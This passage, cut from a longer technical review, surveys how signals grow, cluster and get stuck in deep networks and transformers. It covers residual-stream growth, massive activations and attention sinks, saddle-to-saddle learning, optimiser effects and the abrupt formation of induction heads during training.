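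Deep layers contribute little, which *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes directly to the growth of the residual stream. Beam's developers counter this growth by dividing the stream by √n. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead treats the growth as useful because it encodes how deep a layer is. Its method makes the variance of the stream 4 to 100 times larger in a model with 1.3 billion weights, and it reports better results from added depth than with damping.

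### A gain of 3,000 across the layers

Hyper-connections, a recent design, split the residual stream into several parallel streams, typically four, and mix them at every layer with a learned matrix. An early signal then reaches a late layer through the product of all the matrices in between. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this product in a DeepSeek model with 27 billion weights. Its gain peaked at about 3,000, compared with an ideal of 1. An average factor of about 1.14 per matrix is enough to reach that over 60 matrices. The loss and the size of the gradient both surged around training step 12,000. Dropping the mixing matrices was unattractive because they accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss that hyper-connections brought.

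Xie and colleagues instead required each mixing matrix to have non-negative entries and every row and column to add up to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot enlarge the signal. The product of any number of such matrices has the same property, so the guarantee holds at any depth. DeepSeek later used the method in a model with 1.6 trillion weights, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

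The constraint rules out growth but not fading. If two streams mix with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their average stays the same, but the difference between them shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per layer. After 50 layers it would be about 0.00001 of its original size, unless the layers' own outputs renewed it. The constraint also does not affect another gain, a learned factor of up to 2 on what each layer writes into the streams. *Motif 3* (2026) lowers that limit to 1 during training to stop repeated amplification from producing extreme values in deep layers.

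### Tokens that attract each other

Attention adds positive feedback between tokens, because a head can move a token's vector towards those of the tokens it attends to. In idealised models where similar tokens match best, this makes them more similar still. Farid describes a version in which each token is a point on a circle, at an angle ψ that changes with depth t:

dψ_i/dt = Σ_j w_ij sin(ψ_j − ψ_i), with w_ij proportional to e^(β cos(ψ_j − ψ_i))

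The sine term pulls token i towards token j, and the softmax weight w_ij strengthens the pull between tokens that are already close. When β = 0, all pulls have equal weight, and the equation is the standard model of metronomes synchronising on a movable board. Almost every starting arrangement then ends in a single cluster. When β is large, several clusters form and persist through many layers before they merge.

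In a stack of attention layers with no other components, all token vectors converge on a single shared vector, which is called rank collapse. The differences between the vectors shrink doubly exponentially, like a number squared at every layer (0.1, 0.01, 0.0001). A fully collapsed network would produce the same output at every position in the text.

Farid tested the prediction on the 12-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). He measured the order parameter, which is the length of the average of all the token vectors' directions. It is 0 if the directions cancel and 1 if they are identical. With random weights it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, as the idealised model predicts. In the trained model it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the tokens were strongly aligned from the start and did not become much more so. Tokens can still differ at a value of 0.8, because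 a unit vector with a component of 0.8 along the shared direction has a component of 0.6 perpendicular to it. The idealised model omits the learned query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward components, and nobody has established which of these prevents further clustering.

### Stretching in trained layers

The theory of Poole and colleagues covers only untrained networks. To see what training does, Farid studied two small Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. He measured the most that each layer stretches any small change, beyond the growth of the stream itself. He also measured this maximum for the whole stack, averaged per layer. The table gives natural logarithms, so 0 means no stretching and 2.3 means tenfold.

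| Model | Single layer, before training | Single layer, after | Whole stack per layer, before | Whole stack per layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights, 6 layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.87 | about 1.1 |
| 160 million weights, 12 layers | 0.59 | 2.17 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

In the larger model, total stretching rose only about fivefold, because successive layers increasingly stretched different directions. If the increases in the single layers had simply compounded, the total would have risen by a factor of more than 100 million. For example, if one layer multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, both directions end up unchanged. These results do not show that trained models are in the chaotic phase, since χ describes an average change and Farid measured the most amplified one. He used only eight prompts of 16 tokens, so the pattern may differ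 in longer texts and larger models.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

In most large language models, a few tokens in a text have a handful of activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these massive activations through the Llama and Qwen model families. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, they appear in the second of 32 layers and remain in the residual stream until the 31st, which largely cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

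Massive activations nearly always occur on the first token or on punctuation. More than 98 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary trigger them when placed first. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text and turns it towards a particular direction. An early feed-forward component then amplifies that direction. It multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, so its output grows roughly with the square of the input. When Sun and colleagues trained models with purely linear feed-forward components, massive activations still formed, but they were smaller and built up over several layers. The nonlinearity therefore explains why they appear so abruptly.

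*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this account. Sun and colleagues' derivation assumes that the component's activation function passes its input on almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of the six models they checked. They argue that a single entry of the input vector acts as a switch. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, this entry was 8.8 for the first token, all other entries in that token's vector were below 2, and the output reached about 400.

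They then overwrote the entry and measured the attention that the first token received in the next layer. The token's average share stayed near 0.89 when the entry was above −2.5 and fell to about 0.46 when it was below −7.5. This threshold is steep but oddly placed. In an example text, the other tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 and no massive activations, yet setting the first token's entry within that range left its attention share intact. The rest of the first token's vector must therefore matter too.

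An attention sink is a token that attracts most of the attention regardless of its meaning. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found none in the first two layers of three models at any stage of training. Sun and colleagues attribute the link between sinks and massive activations to saturation in the normalisation step. Once one entry dominates a vector, dividing by the vector's size leaves the others near zero, and making the large entry ten times larger hardly changes the result. The affected tokens therefore have almost the same key in every text, and many heads learn queries that match it. This gives a head a default place for its attention, which is useful because softmax weights must add up to one even when there is nothing relevant to fetch.

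Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations are necessary by training models with 7 billion weights and different forms of normalisation. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Pre-norm plus normalised outputs | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Normalised outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
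| A tanh-like function on each entry | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |

The largest activation fell by a factor of up to 40 while the sinks remained and perplexity did not get worse. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, but their extreme values make it harder to store a model's numbers at low precision. Models can also do without the sinks. When Sun and colleagues added a learned gate that lets each head reduce its output depending on the current token, both sinks and massive activations largely disappeared, with little effect on perplexity.

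## Layers that amplify each other's learning

During training, how fast each layer learns depends on the size of the weights in the other layers. A weight affects the output only through the layers after it, so it receives a small gradient if those layers have small weights. Layers with small weights therefore slow each other's learning. The central positive feedback of training is that as one layer's weights grow, the other layers learn faster.

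### Two weights in a row

The smallest two-layer network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. Suppose the correct output is Sx, where S is the target, and x has mean zero and variance v. Half the average squared error is

L = ½ v (S − ab)²,

and gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b · v(S − ab) and db/dt = a · v(S − ab).

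Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the remaining error, v(S − ab), multiplied by the other weight. If a = 0.01, b learns at a hundredth of the speed it would at a = 1 for the same remaining error.

When a and b start out equal and positive, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys du/dt = 2v u(S − u). This is the logistic equation again, with the solution

ab/S = 1 / (1 + (S/(a₀b₀) − 1) e^(−2Svt)),

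where a₀ and b₀ are the starting weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this curve for v = 1. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the version with v and compare it with a one-layer model. That model has a single weight θ, which learns at the rate v(S − θ). Starting from zero, it follows θ/S = 1 − e^(−vt), so it learns fastest at the very beginning.

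The table shows the share of the target that each model has learned when S = v = 1.

| Time t | One layer | Two layers, from ab = 10⁻⁴ | Two layers, from ab = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.0007 | below 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.04 | below 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.0002 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The one-layer model reaches half the target at t = 0.7. The two-layer model reaches it at t = 4.6 when it starts from 10⁻⁴ and at t = 9.2 when it starts from 10⁻⁸. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2.2 in all three cases, so here the feedback delays the rise without making it faster. During the delay, the product grows about sevenfold per unit of time, but the loss barely falls. At t = 3, the model that started from 10⁻⁴ still has 92 per cent of its original loss.

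### Strong features first

A network has many features to learn at once. Saxe and colleagues studied linear networks, which have no activation functions, and assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The correlations between inputs and outputs then split into independent patterns, each with its own strength S. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, each pattern has its own product ab and its own sigmoid curve. The time to reach half the target is

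t_half = ln(S/(a₀b₀) − 1) / (2Sv),

so strong or common features come first.

Suppose three features all have S = 1, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and every product starts from 10⁻⁴. When the two-layer network has learned 90 per cent of the first feature, it has learned 3 per cent of the second and 0.2 per cent of the third. When the one-layer model has learned 90 per cent of the first, it has learned 68 per cent of the second and 44 per cent of the third. The two-layer network learns one feature at a time because the weaker features are still in their waiting period while it learns the strongest.

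How far apart the rises are depends on how much the features' variances differ. With variances of 1 and 0.8, the features reach their halfway points at times 4.6 and 5.8, so the rises overlap and a plot of the loss would show a single drop. Smaller starting weights move the rises further apart, because they lengthen the wait before each rise but not the rise itself.

Saxe and colleagues tested the predicted curves on a task with 32 items whose 1,000 properties followed a family tree. The curves came close to simulations that started from small random weights, even though such weights do not line up with the patterns. The curves also fitted a network with tanh neurons reasonably well, but the researchers warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

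### From saddle to saddle

At a = b = 0 both gradients are zero, although the loss is not at its minimum. This point is a saddle because, for a positive target, the loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. A network with small starting weights begins close to the saddle and leaves it slowly. Once it has learned its strongest feature, the weights for the other features are still almost zero, so it is close to a second saddle. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau near each saddle, and researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

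*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) contains the first rigorous proof of such step-by-step learning in ReLU networks. The proof covers two-layer networks whose training inputs are all at right angles to each other, in the limit as the starting weights approach zero. Each drop in the loss comes from a single neuron that grows from almost nothing to its final size. The network then fits every training example that activates this neuron, and the neuron stops changing.

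Each dormant neuron grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on which of the examples that activate it the network does not yet fit. An algorithm can therefore calculate the order and timing of the drops from the starting weights, without training the network. When Town and colleagues trained six neurons on 64 examples, the drops came at the calculated times.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, found that the network's weights first turn towards the patterns in the data while the loss stays at its starting value. This phase takes about the same time however small the starting scale ρ is. The strengths then grow, and after a time of s·ln(1/ρ) the network has learned every pattern stronger than 1/(2s). So it learns a pattern of strength 1 at about ½ ln(1/ρ) and one of strength 0.5 at about twice that time, much as the formula for t_half predicts.

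Martin and colleagues also studied the limit where the number of patterns grows with the size of the network. In this limit, the steps in the loss merge into a continuous decline. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even when each feature is learned suddenly. Models of how skills appear with scale build on this idea.

### Three or more small layers

With three weights in a row, the gradient on each contains the product of the other two. If all three equal a, their growth rate is at first proportional to a² rather than a, so small starting weights delay learning much more. For S = v = 1 and starting weights of 0.01, the wait is about 4.6 with two layers, 100 with three and 5,000 with four.

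Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same pattern holds in fully connected networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. The wait depends on r, the number of layers that start at a small scale ε, and hardly on the total depth:

| Number of small layers r | Time to leave the first saddle |
|---|---|
| 1 | independent of ε |
| 2 | proportional to ln(1/ε) |
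| 3 or more | proportional to 1/ε^(r−2) |

A smooth activation function is almost a straight line near zero, so the results for linear networks also apply there. The proof requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the target, because without it the network has no such signal to amplify.

Rawal and DeWeese also found that when their network outputs a single number, several features leave the first saddle together, in fixed proportions, rather than one by one. With one output, the correlations between inputs and output form a single vector, so the signal can grow in only one direction.

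Deep ReLU networks are harder to analyse because a ReLU has a corner exactly at zero. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) that on the fastest route out of the first saddle, the weight matrices of the deeper layers pass on little more than a single direction, though the first few layers may pass on more. They conjecture that the network then visits further saddles and adds directions as it goes. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof for the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. The 2026 results only partly solve this problem, because Town and colleagues treat two-layer networks and Rawal and DeWeese treat only the escape from the first saddle.

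### Starting weights and optimisers

Nam and colleagues call the rule that the size of one layer governs how fast the others change the "dynamical feedback principle". They argue that it explains several phenomena, including sudden gains in ability and delayed generalisation. In their view, researchers should exhaust explanations based on models with layers but no activation functions before looking for more complicated causes.

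The feedback causes a delay only when the weights start small. If ab starts at half the target, the sigmoid has no initial flat stretch. Very wide networks can also avoid the delay, because thousands of weights can fit the target together while each barely moves. Training then resembles the one-layer model, and researchers call this the lazy regime.

The layers must also start out balanced. During training, a² − b² stays constant, so a large initial difference between the layers persists. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0.0001 gives the same product of 10⁻⁴ as two weights of 0.01, but the network reaches half the target at t = 0.6 instead of 4.6, because the large weight lets the small one learn at full speed from the first step. In linear and ReLU networks, a² − b² stays exactly constant. Rawal and DeWeese showed that with smooth activation functions it stays approximately constant until the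 network leaves the first saddle.

For evidence from a nonlinear network, Nam and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which they trained a two-layer ReLU network on many parity tasks. Each task was to tell whether certain bits contained an odd number of ones, and some tasks were much more common than others. After they calibrated the sigmoid model on the first task, it accurately predicted when the network would learn the rest. However, the model started with the parity functions that the network had to discover. A task without such cleanly separate parts would be a harder test of the model.

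The optimiser also affects how strongly layers amplify each other's learning. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so small weights in one layer lead to small steps in the other. Adam weakens this link by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient. Muon, a newer optimiser, weakens it further by making the update to each weight matrix equally large in every direction in which the gradient is not zero.

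*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon on linear networks. In the two-weight example, Muon's rule makes a and b grow at a constant speed, so ab grows as t² and reaches S after a time proportional to √S. All features start to grow immediately, and the weakest ones finish first. The network doesn't pass near the saddles, and the long plateaus disappear.

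They then trained an image classifier with the full version of Muon. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position revealed the label. The network relied on the digit alone for much longer with gradient descent than with Muon. The Muon-trained network was already using the pixel noticeably when its accuracy on images without the pixel peaked. Which optimiser did better on those images depended on how bright the pixel was during training. When the pixel is very bright, it becomes the strongest feature and gradient descent learns it first.

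Learning in sequence can also help a network find a shared structure. In another experiment, a linear network had to apply the same rule across seven input formats and seven output formats, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Gradient descent found a solution that worked for all 49, while simplified Muon fitted the 14 equally well but failed on the other 35.

Dragutinović and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4's developers used Muon, so the waits calculated for gradient descent cannot be assumed to apply to the largest models. Feedback between layers is a plausible cause of abrupt learning in those models, but it still needs to be tested under the optimisers their developers use.

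### Ghosts in recurrent networks

Abrupt learning can also come from repeated use of the same weights. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence by updating an internal state at every step. In memory tasks, the state often has to linger somewhere for a while and then move on. Near the place where it lingers, a single number κ (kappa) describes the state:

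dκ/dt = r + κ²

If r is negative, κ has two resting points, at −√(−r) and √(−r). A state that starts at zero drifts to the lower one and stays there. The two points merge when r reaches zero and vanish when r rises above it, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. When r is slightly above zero, nothing stops the state, but it passes κ = 0 slowly, at speed r. This slow region is called the "ghost" of the vanished resting points. A state that starts at zero escapes after a time of π/(2√r), so dividing r by four doubles the delay.

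Dinc and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust r until the output stayed off for a time T and then switched on. The loss is how long the output is wrong, and the correct value of r is r* = π²/(4T²). In their test, T was 100 and r started at 10r*, where the output switches on 68 time units too early. The gradient is proportional to 1/r^(3/2), so each reduction in r makes the next one larger. According to their formulas, the first 90 per cent of the training steps reduce the error from 68 units to about 50, and the last 10 per cent remove the rest. The loss drops abruptly even though r stays positive and never crosses the threshold at r = 0.

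Another threshold lies at r*/4. If r is below it, the output never switches on during the task, so the loss is constant, the gradient is zero and training cannot recover. A step that is too large can move r from the correct value into this region. The learning rate at which this happens is proportional to 1/T⁵, so doubling the delay requires a learning rate 32 times smaller.

A network of 100 neurons, restricted so that one number summarised its state, reproduced the sudden drop. It had a single resting point after every pass through the training data, so no bifurcation had occurred. With a higher learning rate, the network went through a bifurcation and got stuck. When a less restricted network had to remember which of two cues it had seen, its loss fell in two steps. The loss curve alone would not have shown that a true bifurcation created two stable states during the first drop, while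 ghosts formed during the second.

Unrestricted networks also formed ghosts but tolerated higher learning rates, probably because having more adjustable directions let training avoid the worst regions. The mechanism applies most directly to networks that must store information by keeping a state nearly constant, whereas a transformer can retrieve information from earlier tokens through attention.

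### Products inside attention

A transformer's residual connections give the gradient a path around each layer, so one layer with small weights does not stop the others from learning. But each attention head still contains products, because queries multiply keys and the resulting attention weights multiply values.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, analysed a one-layer transformer trained on sequences in which the next token depends only on the current one. When all weights start small, the query and key matrices hardly change at first, because their gradient also contains the small weights that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. Those outer weights grow first and bring the network to a second saddle. There the query weights grow in proportion to the key weights and vice versa:

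dW_Q/dt = c P W_K and dW_K/dt = c P W_Q

W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, c is a positive constant, and P picks out the direction that the outer weights have already learned. Both matrices grow exponentially along this direction, and attention concentrates on the most frequent token. The token vectors then adjust, which spreads attention out again. When the network finds a new direction, the cycle restarts. Chen and colleagues observed the same stages in experiments on Wikipedia text and simple children's stories.

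Researchers disagree about how much it matters that queries and keys have separate matrices. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a comparison in which merging the two matrices markedly changed the course of learning in a simplified form of attention. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) also merged them in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, and their one-layer transformers still learned in stages. Merging removes the product of the query and key matrices, but the attention weights still multiply the value matrix.

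Yüksel and colleagues studied a task in which the next token depended on three groups of four earlier positions, and the groups differed in importance. All three heads first attended to the most important group. Later, one head moved to the second group, and eventually each head had its own group. They found this sequence in ordinary transformer blocks, with residual connections and normalisation, and with different optimisers. Their proof that learning proceeds in stages covers only a simplified regression version of the task.

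The stages also depended on the data and the starting weights. When the three groups were equally important, the network learned one of them first and the other two together. With less training data, it completed fewer stages before its performance on new sequences began to worsen. If the attention weights of all heads started at exactly zero, the heads received identical gradients and stayed identical, so the network learned only the first pattern.

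## Abrupt formation of attention circuits

Attention heads in different layers can also depend on each other's learning. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a novel mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again later, the circuit raises the model's predicted probability that the next word is "Dursley".

### Two heads that need each other

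In a text of the form A B … A, the circuit predicts B after the second A in three steps:

1. A "previous-token head" in an earlier layer attends from B to the token before it, and adds a record of that token to B's vector. The vector now encodes both B and the fact that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the "induction head" at the second A forms a query for A. This query matches the key at B, because B's vector contains the record of A.
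3. The induction head copies B's identity to the position of the second A, which raises the logit of B.

This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training.

Neither head is much use without the other. While the induction head attends equally to every position, the record at B has no effect on its attention, so the gradient does little to improve the record. The gradient also does little to improve the matching while the earlier head averages over all previous tokens, because the key at B then contains a mixture of them.

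*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces the problem to two numbers, which measure how strongly the first head favours the previous token and how strongly the second head favours matching keys. The calculated loss is almost flat when both numbers are near zero and has a steep cliff where both are around 1. Training that starts on the flat part therefore moves slowly until it reaches the cliff. The calculation assumes that the rest of the network adapts quickly to changes in these two numbers.

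### A jump early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) provided the first evidence from language models. It followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed at that level. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes, as expected if an induction head has to use the output of a head in an earlier layer.

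The jump made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

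k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here σ is the sigmoid function and α is a number the head learns. The change gives an induction head the information it would otherwise get from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, cites this experiment as a forerunner of methods that control where a mechanism forms during training.

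In small models without feed-forward components, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from them and had only about 15 saved versions of each. They also suggest another explanation, that the network may first learn to combine layers during this period, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to appear together.

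### Circuits with some parts already in place

A more direct test is to supply part of the circuit from the start and see whether the jump remains. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, did this with two-layer, attention-only transformers. Each sequence showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, and the model had to label a third image from the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to read them from the context.

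The model soon learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50 per cent accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent. Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with a single induction head and made chosen parts of the circuit behave correctly from start to finish.

| Parts supplied from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
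| Attention to the previous token | Similar plateau and drop |
| Attention to the previous token, and the record of it | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The record and copying | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| The record and matching | Smooth exponential decline |

The plateau disappeared only when the model had just one part left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: recording the previous token, matching queries to keys, and copying. They found the same pattern in a simple model whose output is a product of three learned vectors.

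Learning to copy could also delay the jump, although researchers had often assumed that copying was easy to learn. When there were more possible labels, the model took longer to learn copying but learned matching as quickly as before. More classes of image slowed the learning of matching but not of copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay the formation of induction heads in language models by making copying harder to learn.

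All eight heads in the full network's second layer became induction heads to some extent. Any one could learn the task alone, but more slowly. The strongest head achieved 98 per cent accuracy by itself, and the other seven together achieved the same without it. Removing one head at a time can therefore make a useful head look unimportant.

When a model can form any of several circuits, its starting weights influence which one forms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, in which any two layers can form an induction circuit. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to form when one of its starting parameters was large, but it was generally hard to predict which circuit would form. Models trained from different seeds can therefore develop the same ability in different layers.

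### Small gradients through softmax

Softmax gives attention another way to get stuck. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to the attention that the token already receives, so a useful token that gets little attention also gets little gradient. Suppose that each unit of attention on a useful token lowers the loss by Δ, and that gradient descent adjusts only this token's score. The token's share of attention p then grows as

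dp/dt = Δ p²(1 − p)².

With Δ = 1, the share takes 95 units of time to grow from 1 to 10 per cent, but only 13 more to reach 50 per cent. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, it takes about 1,010 units to reach 50 per cent. Unlike in the logistic equation, dividing the starting value by ten makes the wait almost ten times longer.

In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with a two-step image task. Each image combined two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing. If the digits matched, the network had to name the item at the top right; otherwise, it had to name the one at the bottom left. The loss depended only on the final answer, so the network had to learn to compare the digits without direct training on that step.

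A seven-layer transformer quickly learned to recognise clothing and picked one of the two items at random. Its accuracy then stayed flat, often for hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data), until the model suddenly learned to compare the digits. Some runs had still not improved after 1,000 epochs. A ResNet (an image network without attention) with a similar number of weights learned both steps immediately.

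Every layer of the stuck transformers contained the information about the digits, but the networks did not combine it. Their query and key matrices received gradients about 3 to 10 times smaller than those of the value matrices. The networks attended mainly to the clothing and gave the digits a small, nearly uniform share of attention. This pattern matches neither of the two extremes that earlier work had linked to small gradients, where attention either concentrates on very few tokens or spreads evenly over all of them.

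Hoffmann and colleagues then replaced the usual softmax with NormSoftmax. The usual softmax divides the attention scores by a fixed number, which was 8 in their network. NormSoftmax divides them by their standard deviation when that is smaller than this number, which enlarges the differences between scores that are close together.

| Version | Runs that improved suddenly | Average epoch of the improvement |
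|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| Standard, with rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 |
| Scores divided by 1/3 instead of 8 | 10 of 10 | 67 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 |

In a harder version of the task, where the digits and the clothing could swap places, rescaling the gradients failed in all four runs, while NormSoftmax succeeded in three. Larger gradients alone are not enough, because a stuck network's gradients come mostly from the clothing and so improve the wrong part of the solution.

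When Hoffmann and colleagues extended training to 3,000 epochs, all four runs of the standard networks succeeded under every learning-rate schedule they tried, so these networks had not been permanently stuck. NormSoftmax also made a sudden improvement come earlier in RoBERTa, a language model they trained on Wikipedia.

### Progress during the plateau

Softmax cannot be the only cause of such plateaus, because they also occur without it. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The model read 16 numbers and had to output the sum of each number and the one before it, modulo 17. The first output was a copy of the first number. Every training step used new examples, so the model could not succeed by memorising.

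The model learned the first output quickly, but the loss then plateaued. Within about 50 steps, about 80 per cent of its outputs were identical to the one that followed. The hidden states at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. This collapse was absent at the start, so it came from training, and it appeared after the attention layer.

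Attention was already improving during the plateau. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total absolute attention that fell on the correct positions. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the early growth came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Over the same period, the outputs became less repetitive and the hidden states became less similar.

To test whether attention controlled the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention values at the correct positions by a constant. A factor of 10, applied from the first step, made the model learn sooner and limited the peak similarity to about 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened the plateau and the collapse. Gopalani and Hu also started some models with parts from a fully trained one. Supplying the correct attention removed the plateau, but supplying the feed-forward component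 or the token vectors did not.

The plateau was longer with softmax than with linear attention, so softmax can add to the delay. Linear attention still multiplies queries, keys and values, and the feedback between these factors may explain the rest of the delay. Gopalani and Hu do not establish why attention learns slowly on these tasks.

Larger models go through a similar collapse early in training. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity between hidden states rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

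### Attention patterns from a later version

Trained language models also provide evidence that learning where to attend is the bottleneck. Baherwani and colleagues, whose ten-seed study found abilities appearing abruptly at different steps, took the last saved version of a Pythia model that failed a question and the first that answered it correctly. Without changing the earlier version's weights, they replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the later version. This recovered most of the improvement. In the test with a repeated sequence of numbers, the heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy, as in an induction circuit. They chose the heads by their effect on the same question, so the result may somewhat overstate the recovery.

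They also trained small transformers on a task in which each cell in a row changed according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The model had to infer which of 256 rules applied. Making the rows longer did not change the rules, but the model had to find the three relevant cells among more cells. The plateau lengthened roughly in proportion to the row, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length. This agrees with the calculation for softmax, where a useful token takes longer to gain attention if it starts with a smaller share.

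Adding heads also helped, possibly because each extra head is another chance to find the right pattern. The researchers did not test how well these results carry over to models with more than a billion weights or to more complex abilities.

### Induction heads before attention sinks

Induction heads and attention sinks both involve large changes in attention, but they can form at very different times. Xu examined ten saved versions each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The first two are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for any one token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other position.

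| Model | At least three induction heads by | At least half of all heads with a sink by |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 419 billion |

Attention sinks became widespread in OLMo after 11 times as many training tokens as the induction circuit needed, and in OLMoE after 21 times as many. The start of sink formation in Pythia is less clear, because about a tenth of its heads already had a sink in the version where induction heads first appeared. OLMoE's induction heads may have formed well before 20 billion tokens, the point at which its developers published their earliest version.

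Xu's results are compatible with the early jump that Olsson and colleagues found, but they cannot show how abrupt it was because there were no measurements between 1.1 billion and 6.3 billion training tokens. Over that interval, the attention that Pythia's strongest induction head gave the correct token rose from about 4 times the typical level to 172 times.

Sinks spread in different patterns in the two models trained on the same collection of text. In OLMo, the share of heads with a sink jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between consecutive saved versions, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. In OLMoE, it rose more gradually, from 3.5 per cent at 20 billion tokens to 42 per cent at 104 billion and 51 per cent at 419 billion. The two OLMo versions are 147 billion tokens apart, so the jump could look gradual if versions between them were available.

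The induction circuit also kept changing after it formed. The heads in the first detectable circuit and the final one overlapped by only about a third. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads gave the correct token more than 150 times the typical attention when they first appeared, but at most 3 times by the end of training. The heads behind an ability can therefore keep changing while the ability itself remains stable.

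### A phase transition in the amount of data

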